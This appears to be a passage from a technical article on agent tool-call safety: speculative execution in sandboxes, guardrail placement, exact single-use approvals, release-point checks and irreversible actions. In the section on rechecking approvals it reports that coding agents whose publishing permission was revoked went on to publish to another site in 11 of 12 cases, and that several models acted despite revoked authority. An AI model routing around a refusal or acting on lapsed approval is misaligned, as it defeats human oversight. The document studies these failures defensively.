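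Later systems run the guessed call in a sandbox, a private copy of the agent's files where it can make changes without affecting the originals. This suits coding agents, whose slowest calls are mostly builds and tests. In the recordings that *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed, the 17% of calls that lasted a second or more took up 97% of all tool time. Irreversible acts such as sending a message are usually quick, so holding them until their turn loses little time.

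AOSpec runs likely slow calls in copies and notes which version of the files each copy started from. When the agent makes its real choice, AOSpec reuses a result only if two equations hold:

guessed call = actual call, and version copied = current version

The first tests binding and the second tests freshness. AOSpec tests the starting state directly, so it does not have to predict every step in between. A single predicted step was right 20.9% of the time, but a chain of five was entirely right only 1.2% of the time. In replays of recorded sessions, AOSpec cut average running time by 11.8% to 32.5%, with the largest savings when the agent's model wrote fastest. It does not run calls early if their effects would reach outside the copy.

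*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) records which files each call read, so a change to an unrelated file does not invalidate the result. If the system checks a program's syntax early and the agent then edits the same file, the system discards the outdated result and runs the check again. If a test depends on a service that the agent is about to restart, the system prepares the copy but waits for the restart before running the test.

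TomasuLLM may finish calls in any order, but it makes their results official only in the agent's order, as a processor does with instructions. Calls with irreversible effects run in the ordinary sequence. Across three sets of coding tasks, agents worked 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast. The team audited 4,010 decisions to accept or reject an early result and found no wrong acceptances. If those decisions are typical, the true rate of wrong acceptances is probably below 0.1%.

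Speed-ups of this kind do not always carry over to other tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, adapted the *Speculative Actions* agent to airline customer service. The adapted agent took 666 seconds per task and succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 305 seconds and 86% for the strong model working alone. They were comparing it with their own system, so a version its inventors had tuned might do better.

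### Why a confident guess is not a safe one

A tempting shortcut is to run an irreversible call early if the system is confident enough in its guess. Song and colleagues simulated this for SpecMem, their system that guesses a user's next tool call from the user's earlier ones. Each run had 400 calls to a mixture of harmless tools and tools that could move money, delete data or do other permanent damage. The team compared three policies, and their totals work out as follows per run:

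| Policy for running a guess early | Wrong irreversible acts | Correct irreversible acts run early | Safe calls run early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 124 | 41 | 214 |
| Irreversible calls only above a confidence threshold | 40 | 30 | 214 |
| Only calls to tools declared safe | 0 | 0 | 214 |

The confidence threshold performed badly, starting 30 correct acts early but also letting through 40 harmful ones. With declarations instead, about 41 correct calls had to wait for the model to confirm them, while the 214 safe ones still ran early.

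Users in the simulation often switched to a different target, which made wrong guesses common, so the counts do not predict how often this would happen in practice. But the underlying problem also appeared in the team's replays of benchmark tasks. SpecMem measures confidence by how closely a new request resembles an old one, and wrong guesses reached a similarity of 0.9995 out of 1. For example, "Send $200 to Anna" and "Send $200 to Anne" have nearly the same wording but different recipients. A threshold of 0.9 would have let through 33% to 60% of the wrong guesses.

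The last row shows zero because the system never runs a dangerous call early, but this depends on the declarations being true. Atomix also depends on correct labels. In a test, it held back all 500 invalid emails and released all 500 valid ones, after somebody had correctly labelled emails as irreversible. Labelling is hard to get right, and the automatic labeller in the *Ghost Tool Calls* prototype scored only 0.45 out of 1 at identifying the type of effect, judged against labels from Claude Opus 4.7. An unlabelled tool should therefore count as irreversible until somebody has examined it.

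### Put the check beside the tool

Designers also need to decide where to put the check, because a check at the start of a conversation can miss the act. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. Suppose a reception agent passes a customer to a refund agent, which cancels an order and hands over to a third agent to write the reply. Neither kind of guardrail runs on the refund agent. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that creates the side effect, so that it runs no matter which agent calls the tool.

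The check should also get its facts from a source other than the agent. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes software that intercepts each tool call, treats it as untrusted and looks up the relevant facts in the service's own records. If the agent claims that the customer has agreed, the software does not accept the claim unless the records confirm it.

The main drawback is the developer time needed to write a separate check for each sensitive tool. Each check also runs on every call to its tool instead of once per conversation.

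### Approve one exact act

Many agents pause and ask a person before a risky step. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agents relied on some form of approval while running. The paper also tested whether the action that ran could differ from the one approved. It could in four of the eight agent systems where this was testable.

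Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found the same problem in 17 published security notices about three agent products. The flaws have all since been fixed. In 12 of the notices, the approval did not cover what the agent did (a binding failure). In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed (a freshness failure).

A sound approval therefore specifies the exact action and the conditions that justified it, and can be used only once. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that gets approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. If the company then blocks the supplier, the approval lapses, even though the invoice and the agent's request have not changed. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes saving the approved call and later running the saved copy. This keeps the arguments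 from changing but would not detect that the supplier had been blocked.

Checking each condition separately can also go wrong. In Santos-Grueiro's example, somebody approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and somebody approves the change again but later withdraws that second approval. A careless check asks whether a live approval exists (the first one does) and whether an approval matches the current version (the second one does). Both answers are yes, yet nobody's live approval covers version 8. With a for an approval and c for a condition, the check has to establish the first of these statements and not merely the second:

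∃a ∀c: a satisfies c

∀c ∃a: a satisfies c

A single approval must satisfy every condition. The drawback of strict approvals is that people have to approve again whenever a relevant detail changes.

### Look again at the release point

An approval can lapse before the agent uses it, but Santos-Grueiro reports that LangChain and OpenHands, two popular frameworks for building agents, run an approved call without rechecking the approval.

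In one of the tests, coding agents fixed a bug and prepared to publish the result, but lost their permission before publishing it. A service that checked only the files let all 12 revoked changes go live, while one that checked the permission as part of publishing let none through. After being refused, the agents in 11 of 12 cases published to a test site they were still allowed to use, so the refusal did not end the task.

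Telling the agent about the change is not a reliable substitute. A timely notice stopped nearly all unauthorised actions by three of five models, but fewer by the other two. Without a notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change themselves.

The final check added less than a millisecond on average, or about 2%, to an operation that took 47 to 57 ms. The check and the change must happen in one atomic operation, which is difficult when one service holds the approvals and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the other service uses up as it makes the change.

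If a database can hold a change before making it final, the last check can examine the result as well as the request. Zhang and colleagues tested this with database commands that looked correct but had hidden effects, such as triggering an automatic rule that added an extra record. A check on the commands alone accepted all 27 wrong results. Their system, EffectMatch, compared the pending changes with the approved ones and rejected all 27. On a separate set of simulated business tasks, it added a median of about 1 ms. A further check that no other route could change the data raised the time for one database operation from 13 to 29 ms, mainly because it opened new connections.

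### Treat silence as a refusal

If the reviewer does not answer in time, the agent should not act, and the refusal should be final. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a gate that rejects a request when its time runs out and keeps rejecting it even if a valid approval arrives later. Otherwise someone could click "Allow" on an old request and trigger an action that everyone else believes was rejected.

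*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, describes a case in which a user stops the agent but an approval request stays on the screen, and clicking "Allow" still runs the step. It recommends repeating tests for such faults 30 times because they may depend on timing, though 30 runs would still usually miss a rare one.

An outage at the reviewer also stops legitimate work. For irreversible actions, such as the shop's refund, this usually does less harm than acting without a check.

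### Hold what nobody can undo

An irreversible action may depend on several checks, such as a fraud check, a person's approval and the success of an earlier booking. The action has to wait for all of them, but the rest of the agent's work can continue. In *Stop Means Stop*, an email that needs approval is held while other branches of the same task keep reading from a database. Atomix reports a held email to the agent as "queued". If the agent treated the email as sent, it might wrongly tell the customer that it had gone.

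Results from SpecAgent, a system built by Wang and colleagues, suggest that an agent can be checked before every change and still be fast. A small model does the routine work and reads data immediately, but pauses before the first action that would change anything. A much larger model then reviews the steps so far and either approves the action or replaces the first bad step. On airline tasks this took 126 seconds instead of 305, with the same 86% success rate as the large model alone. On retail tasks it took 88 seconds instead of 162, with a success rate of 87.7% compared with 88.6%. Much of the time saved comes from using a smaller model, and the larger model can still approve a mistake.

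### Approval fatigue and delay

Strict approvals add to the fatigue caused by frequent requests, since each new amount or recipient needs a new approval. Sorting calls by their effects can reduce the number of requests. If an agent makes 200 calls a day and ten are irreversible, requiring approval only for those ten removes 95% of the requests.

Standing rules can reduce approval delays further. For example, a shop might allow refunds of up to $50 on returned orders, with a limit of 20 a day. Santos-Grueiro's design accepts such rules provided that the approval service checks whether the recorded rule covers each exact action. OpenAI suggests that a separate reviewer, which can be software, should see the exact proposed action and only the context it needs. It also suggests that a person should decide ambiguous or high-risk cases.

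Kodathala and colleagues tested simulated approvers and language models rather than people, so how well people would then perform is uncertain. A person who sees ten clear requests probably reads them more carefully than one who sees 200, which is a reason to expect an improvement, but the study did not measure this.

The objection about delay has little force against automatic checks at the release point. A millisecond is at most 0.02% of a reasoning step that lasts five seconds or more. Human review is much slower, but the agent can work on something else in the meantime, as *Agent-First Tool API* proposes. If the review takes R minutes and the agent has W minutes of other useful work, the added delay is:

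max(0, R − W)

A ten-minute review delays an agent by only two minutes if the agent has eight minutes of other work to do in the meantime. But the facts can change during a long review, so the final check will reject some actions, and somebody will have to review them again.

### Outside services with no undo

Many outside services cannot hold a change for inspection or reverse it afterwards. EffectMatch, by Zhang and colleagues, matches its protection to what each service allows. If the service offers drafts, EffectMatch inspects the draft before making it final. If the service has no drafts but EffectMatch controls the only route to it, EffectMatch builds the request itself from the approved details and attaches a key that stops the service from acting twice. With less control, EffectMatch can restrict the requests that pass through it and examine the outcome, but cannot undo anything.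 It then blocks any steps that depend on a wrong or unclear outcome.

Lost replies are particularly hard to handle. If the connection fails after an agent sends a payment request but before the reply arrives, sending a new request could pay twice, and assuming success could leave the bill unpaid. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats the result as unknown and requires the agent to find out what happened to the original request before trying again. LEANGUARD records the call before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

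For these services, the agent must finish every check before it sends the request. Even then, a task with two irreversible actions can stop halfway, with a payment made and a delivery order refused. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Atomix cannot prevent this, because no software layered on top of the two services can guarantee that both actions succeed or both fail. Designers can still choose which action comes first, so if the delivery company allows free cancellation, the agent should order the delivery before it pays.
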